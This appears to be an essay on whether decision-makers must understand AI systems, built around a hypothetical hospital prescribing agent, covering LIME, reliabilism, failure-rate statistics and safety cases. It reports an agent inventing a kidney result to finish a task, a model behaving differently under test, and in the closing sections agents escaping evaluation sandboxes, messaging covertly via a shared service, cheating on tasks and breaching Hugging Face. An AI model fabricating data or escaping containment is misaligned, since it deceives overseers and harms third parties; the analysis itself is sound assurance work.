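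The rule is equally false in both decisions. When the director uses it to choose whom to check, the exceptions take up some of the pharmacist's time, but when the software uses it to change doses, they harm patients. Elgin makes the general point with car buyers. An economist who wants to explain overall sales can treat all buyers as rational, because their individual quirks cancel out. A psychologist who wants to know why teenage boys like flashy cars can't do this, because those quirks are what the psychologist is trying to explain. So a director's approval of a rule for one decision does not extend to the next.

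### Whether understanding has to be true

Most of Elgin's critics accept that false models are useful, but many deny that the false parts belong to the understanding itself. Ross (2021), in *The Truth About Better Understanding?*, finds two arguments in Elgin's work. The first is that scientific understanding cannot consist mainly of truths, because idealisations such as the gas law are central to science and scientists have no plans to replace them. The second is that understanding can improve even when the beliefs involved are still false. An eight-year-old who thinks humans descended from apes has some grasp of evolution, and more than one who thinks they descended from butterflies, although strictly speaking humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not an ape. Copernicus likewise improved on earlier astronomers while holding that the earth's orbit was a circle.

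Gordon defends a middle position, taken from Kvanvig, that to understand a subject, a person's central beliefs about it must be true, but their peripheral beliefs need not be. She adds that a belief is central if being wrong about it would seriously damage the person's ability to predict and reason reliably about the subject. Someone who dates the start of Socialist realism in Russian art to 1931 instead of 1932 can still understand modern Russian history, but someone who wrongly believes that a relative committed a series of murders will misjudge almost everything about him. Gordon says that Copernicus did not understand the cosmos, which nobody understands today either, but he did understand how the earth moves in relation to the sun. His mistake about the sun's fixed position in space was not central to that.

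Elgin replies that the circular orbit is harder to treat as peripheral, and that the gas laws are false and yet central to how scientists understand gases. Her point about the orbit is weakened by the fact that its two axes are almost equal. Treating it as a circle did little damage to predictions about the earth's path, so the mistake may count as peripheral on Gordon's test. The attraction between molecules in a thin gas may also count as peripheral. But that attraction is central in a compressed gas, so on Gordon's view what must be true depends on what a person is trying to do. That is close to what Elgin means by "true enough". At the hospital, the exceptions to the crude rule are peripheral to choosing whom to check but central to halving doses.

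Ross is stricter and holds that understanding consists only of truths, which people can recover from falsehoods. In his example, a man from Espoo tells a London bartender that he comes from Helsinki, the larger city next door. The bartender gains a false belief but also learns that the man is Finnish and used to cold winters, and would probably have learned less from the true answer. Similarly, the child who believes in ape ancestors also learns that humans have non-human ancestors and that they changed gradually. Ross then imagines two children who know all these truths, only one of whom also believes that humans descended from apes. It is hard to see how that extra belief improves the child's understanding of evolution.

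This is persuasive about the child but less so about the gas law. Insa Lawler and Collin Rice had already argued that scientists extract truths from false models. Elgin doubts that scientists can then discard the model, because it may be the only reason to believe what they extracted. "We understand in terms of our models, not despite them," she writes. She concedes to another critic, Tamer Nawar, that she has not proved such falsehoods are indispensable to science.

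Bengson (2020), in *True Enough, by Catherine Z. Elgin*, rejects Elgin's main argument altogether. He holds that her own view mishandles the contributions science makes through false claims, cannot account for other kinds of intellectual improvement, and rules out many simple comparisons of understanding. Elgin's *Replies* does not respond to him. The objection about comparisons looks serious. Copernicus's account and Newton's may each have been as reasonable as any alternative at the time, so reflective equilibrium alone does not explain why Newton understood the planets better. Elgin could answer that Newton's account supports more and better inferences. She would then have to say what makes an inference better, which is hard to do without mentioning that its conclusions are true, or nearly so.

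The hospital does not need to settle this. Elgin, Gordon and Ross all allow that a person can come to understand something by reasoning with a partly false picture, but none of them would excuse a picture that leads to false conclusions about what the person has to decide. Unlike the child, who does not know that the belief is false, the physicist knows that the gas law is false and when to stop using it. The director has to be in the physicist's position, because someone who simply believed the crude rule would see no reason to refuse the supplier's offer to halve doses.

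### Explanations that are unfaithful to the model

A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method, or the model itself, produces afterwards. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) describes the well-known method LIME. If a bank's opaque model refuses a loan, LIME makes many altered copies of the application, such as ones with a higher salary or a smaller debt, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula, a weighted sum of the applicant's features, to the results, with the copies most like the real application counting most. The weights in the formula indicate which features mattered most to the refusal.

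The formula works nothing like the neural network, and it sometimes gives a different answer. According to Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin holds that such explanations "must be wrong" and that people should stop using opaque models for high-stakes decisions. Babic and colleagues, quoted by Fleisher, say that users end up with "ersatz understanding", meaning that they feel they understand the model better but don't.

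Fleisher answers that the same objection would count against the gas law. Idealised models in science misrepresent what they describe, but scientists still gain real understanding from them. So an explanation can help someone understand an AI model without matching it perfectly or working in the same way. One image classifier reliably told wolves from huskies, but LIME showed that it was relying on snow in the background, because the wolves in its training pictures appeared with snow. LIME's formula was a crude approximation of the network, but it revealed what the developers most needed to know.

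Fleisher is right that inaccuracy alone is no reason to reject an explanation. Sullivan also points out that science has not traditionally required strict truth, and she is concerned with how to separate idealisation from deception. The comparison with the gas law is weak, though, because physicists know at what pressures the law becomes inaccurate. LIME can measure how well its formula matches the model near one application, and it alerts the user if it cannot find a decent match, but this is no evidence about applicants with very different finances. Rudin's warning therefore still applies to a bank manager who reads ten such explanations and concludes that the model mostly goes by income, which is more than any of them supports.

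How accurate an explanation must be also depends on whom it is for. Fleisher thinks that a bank owes a refused applicant the real reason. If the bank tells her that her income was too low when the decision depended on something else, it has failed her. A developer looking for faults can tolerate explanations that are right nine times in ten, but an applicant who gets one of the wrong explanations has no reason to accept it.

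Rudin prefers models that people can read, and Fleisher agrees that there is strong reason to use them where they are about as accurate as models people can't read. The hospital could use such a model for part of the task. A simple program would struggle with doctors' free-text notes, but it can calculate a dose from a drug and a kidney result. The supplier could have the agent gather the facts and leave the arithmetic to a program that a pharmacist can check line by line. The supplier might instead have the agent write a sentence under each draft to explain the dose. That sentence would lack even LIME's measure of fit, and somebody would have to compare it with what the agent had read.

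### Accounts that hold together because someone left things out

An account may be coherent only because the person who holds it has discarded whatever did not fit. In a passage that Bloomfield quotes, Elgin argues that achieving coherence this way is harder than philosophers imagine. The person's remaining beliefs about the subject are consistent with one another, but they clash with second-order beliefs, such as the person's views about how to treat evidence.

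At the hospital, the director's case might depend on doctors catching wrong doses. The log shows that many of them sign within ten seconds of opening a draft, and the director decides that the clock is faulty. When an audit finds errors that the doctors missed, the director blames a bad week. Two doctors complain that they have no time to read the drafts, and the director dismisses the complaint because they never liked the scheme. These explanations keep the director's account perfectly consistent, but the director would never let a drug company explain away bad results this way.

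Elgin discusses the real case of the Central Park Five, teenagers whom a New York court convicted of a brutal attack they had not committed. They had confessed under duress, their confessions contradicted one another, and they would not have had time to get from one crime scene to the other. Lisa Warenski argues that a theory like Elgin's cannot explain what went wrong, because the story seemed coherent, at least to white New Yorkers. Elgin replies that believing an account is coherent does not make it coherent, and that these contradictions were enough to discredit the case. She seems right, but the court convicted them anyway. A contradiction protects people only if someone points it out and the decision-maker has to respond. The director therefore needs colleagues who can raise the signing times, the audit and the complaints again, and insist on an answer.

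### Events that break the categories

Sometimes people record an awkward fact accurately and still misunderstand it, because they have no category for what happened. Bloomfield thinks reflective equilibrium carries this danger, since people with a settled account tend to fit new events into it. He draws on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who distinguished preliminary understanding from true understanding in a 1954 essay. On his reading, people who face something unprecedented first try to force it into their old frameworks, and begin to understand it only when they admit that it doesn't make sense to them yet. He calls this breakdown of existing categories a rupture, and thinks disasters happen when people dismiss the unprecedented as impossible.

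Whoever designed the hospital's incident form assumed that only people write in the record. The form has boxes for a wrong drug, a wrong dose, a wrong patient and a clerical error. One night the agent cannot open a patient's kidney results, and the record system will not accept a prescription without them, so the agent enters a plausible figure and completes the draft. A nurse notices the wrong figure and ticks "clerical error", and the hospital reminds its clerks to type carefully. Nobody asks what else the agent has made up to finish a task, or whether doctors have treated other patients based on invented results.

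The director only had to change the rule to account for the two patients whose doses were unexpectedly right. The invented result calls for a different kind of response, because the director thought of the agent as something that might misread a record and had never considered that it might falsify one.

Bloomfield suggests that safety cases should include defeaters designed to resist forced coherence, and explicit claims about how the system should behave in future. He presents this as early work and offers no test for telling a rupture from an ordinary oddity. Most oddities in a hospital are ordinary, and a director who treated each one as a rupture could never run the scheme. Writing down expectations in advance would help staff tell the two apart. If the director had listed using old results and misreading a drug's notation as errors the agent might make, a nurse with no knowledge of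 AI could see that an invented kidney result was not on the list.

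## Whether a good track record can replace understanding

Suppose the supplier corrects the fault with old kidney results and then argues that the medical director does not need to understand the agent at all, because the new version has drafted thousands of prescriptions at other hospitals without a wrong dose. The director already relies on lifts, scanners and much of the pharmacy on roughly this basis.

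Several philosophers think a good track record is reason enough to rely on something. Whether it is enough for the AI system depends partly on their arguments and partly on arithmetic.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London has argued from medical history that accuracy matters more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilize patients' moods for half a century though its mechanism is still uncertain. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, counts London among the main critics of the view that AI systems must be explainable.

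London adds that explanations can do harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much of the breast as they could, because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that it didn't. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but when researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, more of them developed cancer and died than in the comparison group. London concludes that where doctors know little about causes, a blanket preference for simple models over more accurate opaque ones is a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretable systems against this charge.

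The history London recounts is a strong argument against accepting a plausible explanation in place of a trial. It gives less support to relying on a system without understanding it, because London asks for a lot in place of explanation. He wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks for which someone has shown it to be accurate, developers to look for the conditions in which it becomes inaccurate, and hospitals to compare it with ordinary care and check it again as care changes. Nobody could do this without understanding the task and the conditions fairly well.

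One of London's own examples shows why. Researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated patients with asthma as lower risk than average. Hospitals usually sent those patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. The researchers chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network correctly predicted the risk of death under the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs intensive care. He seems right, but a hospital that knew only the network's accuracy could easily have made this mistake. To avoid it, somebody had to know that the data recorded what happened after treatment.

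### Trusting what a reliable process produces

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) use the theory of knowledge to support a similar attitude. Under their view, computational reliabilism, people are justified in believing a system's results if they come from a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their hypothetical example, staff are justified in trusting the chemotherapy doses a system calculates because the system is reliable, even if no human could follow the calculation.

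They also doubt that looking inside an AI system would help as much as people expect. Suppose a second program shows which features of a mole led the first to classify it as cancer. The doctor now has to trust the second program, which may have left out a feature that mattered. If the second program is also opaque, the doctor has the same problem as before.

To say what makes a system reliable, Durán and Jongsma adapt four indicators from earlier work by Durán and Formanek on computer simulations:

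- developers have checked its results against known solutions and experimental data;
- they have tested whether its results reflect core features of the model or are artefacts of a poor simplification;
- it has a history of successful and unsuccessful use;
- experts in the field have evaluated it.

Only one of these is a track record. The other three require people who understand the system or its subject, so computational reliabilism mostly moves the need for understanding from the user to developers and specialists. Durán and Jongsma would also add some transparency to the list. Their formal definition is too weak for the director's purpose, because an agent that got one dose in fifty wrong could meet it. The definition requires only that a reliable system's next results are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable system that has been lucky.

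Durán and Jongsma don't claim that reliability is enough to justify acting. In one of their examples, an algorithm detects a premature baby's raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects, and both groups would say they were putting safety first. The doctors can all be justified in believing the warning and still disagree about what to do. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's argument compelling but still see reasons for fear, focusing on the same gap between believing and acting.

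### Reliable for which patients

In the supplier's original trial, the agent got 494 of 500 drafts right, or 98.8%. Among the eight patients whose kidneys had worsened enough to change a dose, it got two right, or 25%. When the agent drafts for another such patient, the process it uses is 98.8% reliable if we define that process as drafting prescriptions, but 25% reliable if we define it as drafting them for patients with worsening kidneys. Philosophers call this the generality problem, a decades-old difficulty for reliabilist theories of knowledge. Durán and Jongsma come close to it when they observe that Watson for Oncology, a system that advised on cancer treatment, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and at a hospital in Copenhagen.

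A decision-maker may therefore need explanations, which help to show when a system is operating outside its area of competence. A track record is an average over past cases, and the ward doctor needs to know whether today's patient resembles them. Buijsman points out that the mistakes of opaque systems are hard to anticipate. For example, Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway. The moon's colour and shape make the error easy to explain afterwards, but few people would have predicted it. Users may also fail to notice when a system's performance declines. In one experiment that Buijsman describes, people who had received only correct answers from a chatbot, without explanations, relied on it just as much after it got worse.

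Testing more kinds of patient, as a reliabilist could suggest, would help, but there are far too many kinds to test them all, so somebody has to choose. The pharmacist went back to the patients with worsening kidneys because she had an idea of how the agent read a record. That idea partly explained the agent's behaviour, and she did not need to know anything about the neural network to form it.

Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results in practice, those results give no reason to replace it with a less accurate one. But he would often prefer to give the system a different job. In one project, an AI system suggests possible diagnoses for a patient who may have sepsis, and tests that would reduce the uncertainty. The doctor then makes the diagnosis from tests that doctors understand. In another example, a health insurer's system pays claims that it scores highly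 and passes the rest to employees, who decide without its help.

The hospital could have the agent list each patient's drugs, weight and dated test results, and leave the doctor to prescribe the dose. The doctor could then explain the dose without mentioning the agent. This would save less time, and the doctor would still be relying on the agent to include every result.

### One dose and three questions

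The debate is confusing partly because people who ask for "an explanation" want different things. Suppose the agent drafts a prescription for 5 milligrams of a blood thinner for an elderly patient. One person might ask what caused the agent to write 5, and perhaps it read the kidney result from the day of admission. Another might ask whether 5 is the right dose, which a doctor can work out from the patient's age, weight, latest kidney result and the prescribing guidance. A third might ask whether the hospital should let the agent draft such prescriptions at all. That depends on how often it is wrong, how serious its errors are, who catches them, who is harmed by the rest, and how well the junior doctors would do without it.

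A good answer to one of these questions may not help with the others. The agent can reach the right dose by a faulty method if the patient's kidney function has not changed since admission. A policy can be justified even if it is certain to produce some wrong doses, because junior doctors make dosing errors too. A single correct dose is very little evidence that the policy is sound.

The history of aspirin that London cites supports a policy of using the drug, but it doesn't tell a doctor whether to give it to a patient with a bleeding ulcer. The director is accountable for the policy, while the ward doctor's signature is supposed to confirm that a dose is right. Researchers who want to see inside the network are mostly asking what caused an output.

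### Justifying the policy

In *Justifiability and AI* (2026), Babic, Cohen and Savulescu argue that people can trust a system that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can readily understand it. They base this on a distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John thinks he may have caught a disease that spreads through blood, so he donates blood because the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. His reason explains the donation but does not justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone at risk.

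Babic and colleagues think that post hoc methods such as LIME are meant to provide something like motivating reasons but provide only rationalisations. They recommend asking instead for normative reasons, which people can give without examining the system's inner workings. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* defends post hoc methods, arguing that these approximations can still improve the decisions of clinicians who work with AI.

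They support this by showing that people can trust something without understanding it, and that understanding something can make people trust it less. People trust paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. Their trust rests on clinical trials and on a regulator that they believe cares about patients' safety. But someone could also write a simple, fully transparent program for ranking transplant patients that weighs all the proper factors, but also reduces a patient's chance of fair treatment by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Everyone could understand this program, and they would trust it less once they learned how it works.

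They also compare the review of an AI decision to an appeal in an American court. The appeal judge decides whether to uphold the decision by checking the trial judge's stated reasons for legal errors. The appeal judge does not normally investigate whether a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor secretly favours the police.

Babic and colleagues call an AI system justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical justification for how its expected benefits and harms are distributed. They imagine that an algorithm has placed a patient, Tom, low in the queue for a kidney. He is owed moral reasons for the order of the queue. These might include how badly each patient needs a kidney, how likely each transplant is to succeed, and a rule that race and religion never count. In an extreme version, the algorithm puts fifty older white patients in poor health ahead of fifty young, healthy Black patients,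 including Tom. It is hard to see what could justify that outcome. But if a coin toss had decided the order, someone might defend the procedure as neutral. Babic and colleagues leave open whether a justification should appeal to the process, the outcomes or both, and suspect that the answer differs between fields.

Babic and colleagues want people to write the justifications, because they doubt that a machine can choose between moral principles and because a majority can be wrong, as majorities were about slavery. Not every output needs a justification. Justifying each automated stock trade would make no sense, but a patient who is refused scarce treatment may have a right to a justification. In cases between these, people might be able to apply for one. A duty to give reasons exposes the decision-maker to challenge, makes society stop and think, and shows respect for the person who loses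 out, though Babic and colleagues acknowledge that it can also be used to placate people.

Babic and colleagues are right that the director has to justify a policy, and that a perfect view of the neural network would not do this. But their own examples suggest that justification takes more understanding than they allow. In one, a hospital treats the sickest patients first in a flu outbreak and finds that it is four times as likely to refuse Black patients as white ones. The rule may still be defensible if the white patients really are sicker, but it probably isn't if the hospital's measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients. Babic and colleagues say that this depends on why the imbalance occurs, and finding that out means explaining a pattern in the system's outputs. Similarly, the director cannot defend how the agent's errors are distributed without knowing that they fall on patients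 with worsening kidneys.

The comparison with an appeal works best for a decision already made. The director is deciding whether to keep using the agent, which is more like deciding whether to reappoint the trial judge. An official making that decision would care a great deal about the judge's hidden preference for the police, even if every judgment so far had survived appeal, because knowing about the preference would help predict the next judgment. Doctors also rely on more than trust when they prescribe paracetamol. They lack a complete account of how it relieves pain, but they know that an overdose can destroy the liver and roughly how much is safe.

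### What a clean record shows

Babic and colleagues make reliability a condition of trust, so somebody has to establish it. Let a failure be a draft that could seriously harm the patient, and let p be the chance that any one draft is a failure. If drafts fail independently of one another, the chance of seeing no failures in n drafts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for small p the answer is

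p ≈ 3/n

After n drafts without a failure, the director can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Even if the supplier's trial of 500 drafts had produced no failures, it would have shown only that the rate was below 0.6%. At 200 discharges a week, a rate below 0.6% could still mean more than one harmful draft a week.

Suppose the director wants a rate below 1 in 10,000, or about one harmful draft a year. That takes 30,000 drafts without a failure, or 150 weeks. If there is one failure, the hospital needs more cases to reach the same confidence. The chance of at most one failure is

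(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

This falls to 0.05 when np is about 4.74, so the hospital would need about 47,000 drafts.

| Failure rate to rule out | Drafts needed with no failures | Time at 200 a week | Drafts needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1.5 weeks | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 weeks | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150 weeks | about 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | about 290 years | about 4.7 million |

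The director also has to choose the number of drafts before the trial starts. If the hospital plans for 30,000 drafts but extends the trial to 47,000 after a failure, the agent gets a second chance to pass. An agent that fails on average once in 10,000 drafts would then pass about 8% of the time instead of 5%.

These figures hold only if somebody notices every failure. If the people checking the drafts catch only half of the harmful ones, the hospital needs 60,000 drafts with no recorded failures instead of 30,000.

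The supplier could shorten the wait by pooling records. A hundred hospitals of the same size would produce 30,000 drafts in a week and a half. This is an advantage of software over a junior doctor, who has only one career to learn from. But those hospitals have their own patients, notation and record systems, so the director would need reason to think their drafts resemble this hospital's.

### Why engineers do not rely on testing alone

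For the most dangerous failures, the arithmetic becomes hopeless. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, restate an older result from software engineering. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is about one half. More generally, if people start with no idea of the failure rate, the chance of another m clean hours is

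n / (n + m)

If all we know about a system is that it passed a test without failing, its chance of then running without failure for ten times as long as the test is 1 in 11. Regulators expect catastrophic failures in commercial aircraft to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, engineers would have to run a system for around 115,000 years, or run a thousand copies at once for more than a century.

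Aircraft makers reach such levels because their engineers also examine the design until they have good reason to think that it contains few or no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby report that if the engineers are justifiably 95% confident that there are no faults, then n hours without failure make it likely that about 10n more will follow. An airline can start with a few aircraft and use each year without failure to support the next. This works only if the future resembles the past, so someone has to consider software updates and changes in the environment.

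Bloomfield and Rushby do not think this method is currently feasible for AI, because the models are opaque. They therefore recommend putting as little trust as possible in the AI component and surrounding it with simpler systems that engineers can check. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they say that black-box methods, such as random testing or having people try to make the model misbehave, give "very low confidence". Even for a failure rate such as 1 in 1,000, where direct testing may look feasible, testers would have to draw cases at random from the real mix of use, reproduce the real environment and judge every result correctly.

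A simple protective system for the hospital would be a short program that blocks any dose above the safe maximum for the patient's latest kidney result. It would not catch a missing drug or a dose that was too low, so the hospital would still depend on the signing doctor to catch those errors.

Bloomfield and Rushby warn against simply assuming that two components that do the same job will fail independently. The same applies to the agent and the doctor, because the agent's errors may be the plausible-looking kind that doctors also overlook. If the agent gets one dose in 100 wrong and doctors miss one wrong dose in ten, independent failures would let a wrong dose reach a patient once in 1,000 drafts. But if doctors miss half of the agent's errors, one draft in 200 harms somebody, which is one a week.

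### When old cases stop counting

The rule of three assumes that future cases resemble past ones. At the hospital, this assumption could fail in winter even if the agent doesn't change. In the original trial, 1.2% of drafts contained errors, all for patients whose kidneys had worsened. If twice as many such patients arrive in January, the error rate doubles to 2.4%, or nearly five wrong doses a week. A director needs to know which patients the agent gets wrong, not only the 1.2% rate, to predict this in October rather than find out in January.

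Model updates are a bigger problem. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. If the supplier adopted each new model on release, the hospital would see about 2,100 drafts from one version before the next arrived. Even a perfect record on those drafts could show only that the rate was below about 1 in 700. The old record would still be useful evidence, since an update may leave most of the agent's behaviour unchanged. But to decide how much to rely on it, someone has to know what changed and test the parts that matter.

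Errors may also come in groups. Suppose the agent drafts 30,000 prescriptions without a failure, but its success depends on how each doctor writes notes, and the same sixty doctors wrote all the notes. The hospital has then tested sixty styles of note-taking. When sixty other doctors replace them, the clean record shows only that the agent probably misreads fewer than 5% of styles. If it misreads the notes of three of the new doctors, about ten drafts a week could be wrong, starting the week those doctors arrive.

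A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. The AISI gave this caution about its own finding that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of simulated runs.

### Evidence that connects the model to the ward

Sullivan's argument suggests that the hospital may not need to see inside the model, even though so much can go wrong with a track record. In her view, when people can't use a machine-learning model to understand something, the reason is often a lack of evidence connecting the model to the part of the world it is supposed to be about, rather than the model's opacity. She calls this gap link uncertainty. For example, dermatologists already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous. A model that classifies photographs of moles can build on that evidence even if nobody can follow its calculations.

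Buijsman describes the opposite case, a system that scores people for criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on a technical test. But experts have no reason to think that the shape of a face indicates criminality, and reading every step of the system's calculation would not give them one. The system would therefore be unreliable even by the standards of computational reliabilism.

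Much of what the director does not know is of this kind. Even if researchers could show exactly how the network turns a kidney result into a dose, the director would still have to find out whether the latest result reaches the record before the patient leaves, whether doctors write changes where the agent looks for them, and whether the drug list matches what the patient actually takes at home. A pharmacist could investigate all this by taking a hundred drafts to the wards and comparing them with the patients.

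Sullivan's argument helps less when the doubt is about how the model will behave in conditions that nobody can set up for a test. More evidence from the wards cannot settle that doubt in advance, but some knowledge of the model's internal workings might.

### How far a record can carry the decision

A track record can replace understanding how the agent works where failures are tolerable, frequent enough to count and quickly noticed. The small version of the scheme, with twenty patients a week and a pharmacist checking every draft, meets these conditions. Fifteen weeks without a harmful draft would show that fewer than 1 in 100 drafts are harmful, and the pharmacist would probably catch most of those. The director would need to know which patients the count included, how the pharmacist judged the drafts, and whether the supplier had changed the model in the meantime.

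In the full scheme, the hospital cannot collect enough cases to show a rate of 1 in 10,000 before the next model arrives. The director would also need other evidence, such as a program that blocks excessive doses, a measurement of how many errors doctors catch, and good reasons to think that the remaining errors will not all reach the same patients. To judge that evidence, the director has to understand which kinds of failure the record could have missed. If the supplier can offer only the number of clean drafts, the director should keep the scheme small.

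## What a decision-maker has to understand

A director who cannot base the decision on a count of clean drafts has to understand something else. The director has too many things to choose from, including the neural network, the record system and the habits of sixty doctors. Advice to "understand the system" does not narrow the choice, because a person can study an AI system for months without learning what the decision depends on.

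According to Barrett and colleagues, a decision-maker has to understand four things, two about the choice they face and two about the AI system.

| What the director has to understand | What a director who grasps it can do | The hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
| Why this decision and not another | Name the serious alternatives, say why the hospital set each aside, and say what would reopen the choice | Patients wait too long to go home. The hospital could hire a second pharmacist, or have the agent list drugs and test results and leave the dose to the doctor. |
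| The decision and the consequences of error | Say who suffers if "yes" is wrong, who suffers if "no" is wrong, and how soon anyone would notice | A wrong yes sends patients home on harmful doses. A wrong no leaves tired doctors drafting 200 prescriptions a week. |
| The system in its setting | Say where the system begins and ends, and predict how a change in one part affects the rest | The system includes the agent, the tool that fetches results, each ward's notation and the doctors who sign. The agent can write in the record as well as read it. |
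| The argument that it is safe | Pick out the few claims that carry the argument, and say what would bring it down | The argument depends mostly on doctors catching wrong doses. |

The system card, the benchmark scores, the supplier's letter and the safety case deal almost entirely with the last two rows. The director has to work out the first two without much help, because a supplier is unlikely to make the case for hiring a second pharmacist.

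### Why this decision and not another

Suppose patients at the hospital wait four hours between hearing that they can go home and receiving their medicines, and the supplier offers the agent as a way to shorten the wait. A doctor spends only twenty minutes drafting the prescription, which then sits in the pharmacy's queue for most of the remaining time. An agent that drafted instantly and never made an error would cut the wait from 240 minutes to 220. The director could know exactly how the agent behaves on the wards, what the consequences of its errors would be and why the safety case holds, and would still be accepting a new risk for little benefit.

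Barrett and colleagues therefore fail a decision-maker who has chosen the wrong question, even one who satisfies them on the other three objects. The question determines whose losses the director weighs, which system the director studies, and which claim the safety argument has to support, so a director with the wrong question can be right about everything else and still have no good reason to sign.

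Asking the wrong question can also lead a decision-maker to wrongly reject an AI system. Suppose junior doctors working alone send about four patients a week home with a seriously wrong dose, while the agent, with a doctor checking its prescriptions, would send one. A director who asks only whether the agent is safe may reasonably decide that one such dose a week is too many. If the director instead asked which way of prescribing harms fewer patients, they would accept the agent or look for something better than both.

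An alternative matters only if the hospital could really choose it and it could change the answer. A director can therefore pass this gate, even though any decision has endless alternatives and a critic can always ask why some were left out. A short conversation with the head of pharmacy would have revealed the queue.

Some decision-makers have little say over which question they answer. A regulator usually has to judge the application it receives, even if a different product would have suited hospitals better. Regulators still need to know and state what their approval leaves unsettled. Otherwise, a hospital may read the approval as advice to buy.

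### What a wrong answer would cost

The second object covers what the decision is for, whom it affects and what happens if it is wrong. People often underestimate how long an error can continue before anyone notices. Suppose the agent misreads the notation for a weekly drug and drafts a daily dose, and the signing doctors miss the mistake. The patients fall ill at home over the next week or two, and some go to other hospitals. If three weeks pass before somebody connects the cases, another 600 patients have gone home with prescriptions the agent drafted. If one in a hundred of them takes that drug, six people are taking it daily instead of weekly.

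The director can switch the agent off within the hour but cannot take back the doses. To limit the harm, the hospital would need a list of everyone who went home on that drug and someone to call them that evening. A director who understands the consequences of error will have asked in advance whether the record system can produce that list.

Wrongly refusing to use the agent also does harm. If the agent saves ten minutes on each discharge, the hospital's doctors spend about 33 more hours a week on discharges without it. This harm is harder to see because nobody files an incident report when a doctor has no time to examine a patient properly.

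### The system in its setting

To understand the third object, the director has to decide where the system ends. The agent that invented a kidney result could do so only because someone had let it write in the record. Barrett and colleagues warn that a safety case may be coherent only because its writers drew the system's boundary too narrowly. If the supplier's case stops at the draft, for instance, it can leave out the doctor who signs the draft without reading it.

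OpenAI misjudged a boundary in July 2026, with more serious results. It was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), and OpenAI had left off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

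OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and an outside investigation show that several assumptions about the isolation were false. The first was that agents without permission to use the internet could not reach it. They reached it through a shared internal service that OpenAI had provided so they could install software.

OpenAI had also meant to isolate the agents in different runs from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR, which evaluates frontier models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. They describe these agents as often unreliable, so the counts are approximate.

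Another assumption was that tests had shown the sandbox to be secure. OpenAI had tested and validated it, but only against the weaknesses it had thought to look for. The agents combined flaws that nobody had discovered, and were better at finding new ones than the sandbox's designers had allowed for. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the controls as a balance between security and usefulness, based on its "understanding of the threat at the time".

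OpenAI did not monitor the agents' reasoning in these evaluations, though someone outside the test could easily have assumed it did, because it monitored reasoning in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A safety result for the public product therefore provided very little evidence about how the same model would behave in the test, and vice versa.

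The agents' motives were also hard to predict. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may have been impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks kept trying, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another came from this group. Most had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating. They carried on because they believed the scorer would also check how they had found it, but it did not. An engineer who understood the test could therefore have wrongly expected the agents to stop once they had the answer.

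OpenAI had some of the relevant facts well before July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs. According to OpenAI's technical report, in late May an internal team saw an agent posting messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders to a security alert traced odd network activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. At that point, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the message board existed or why the messages mattered.

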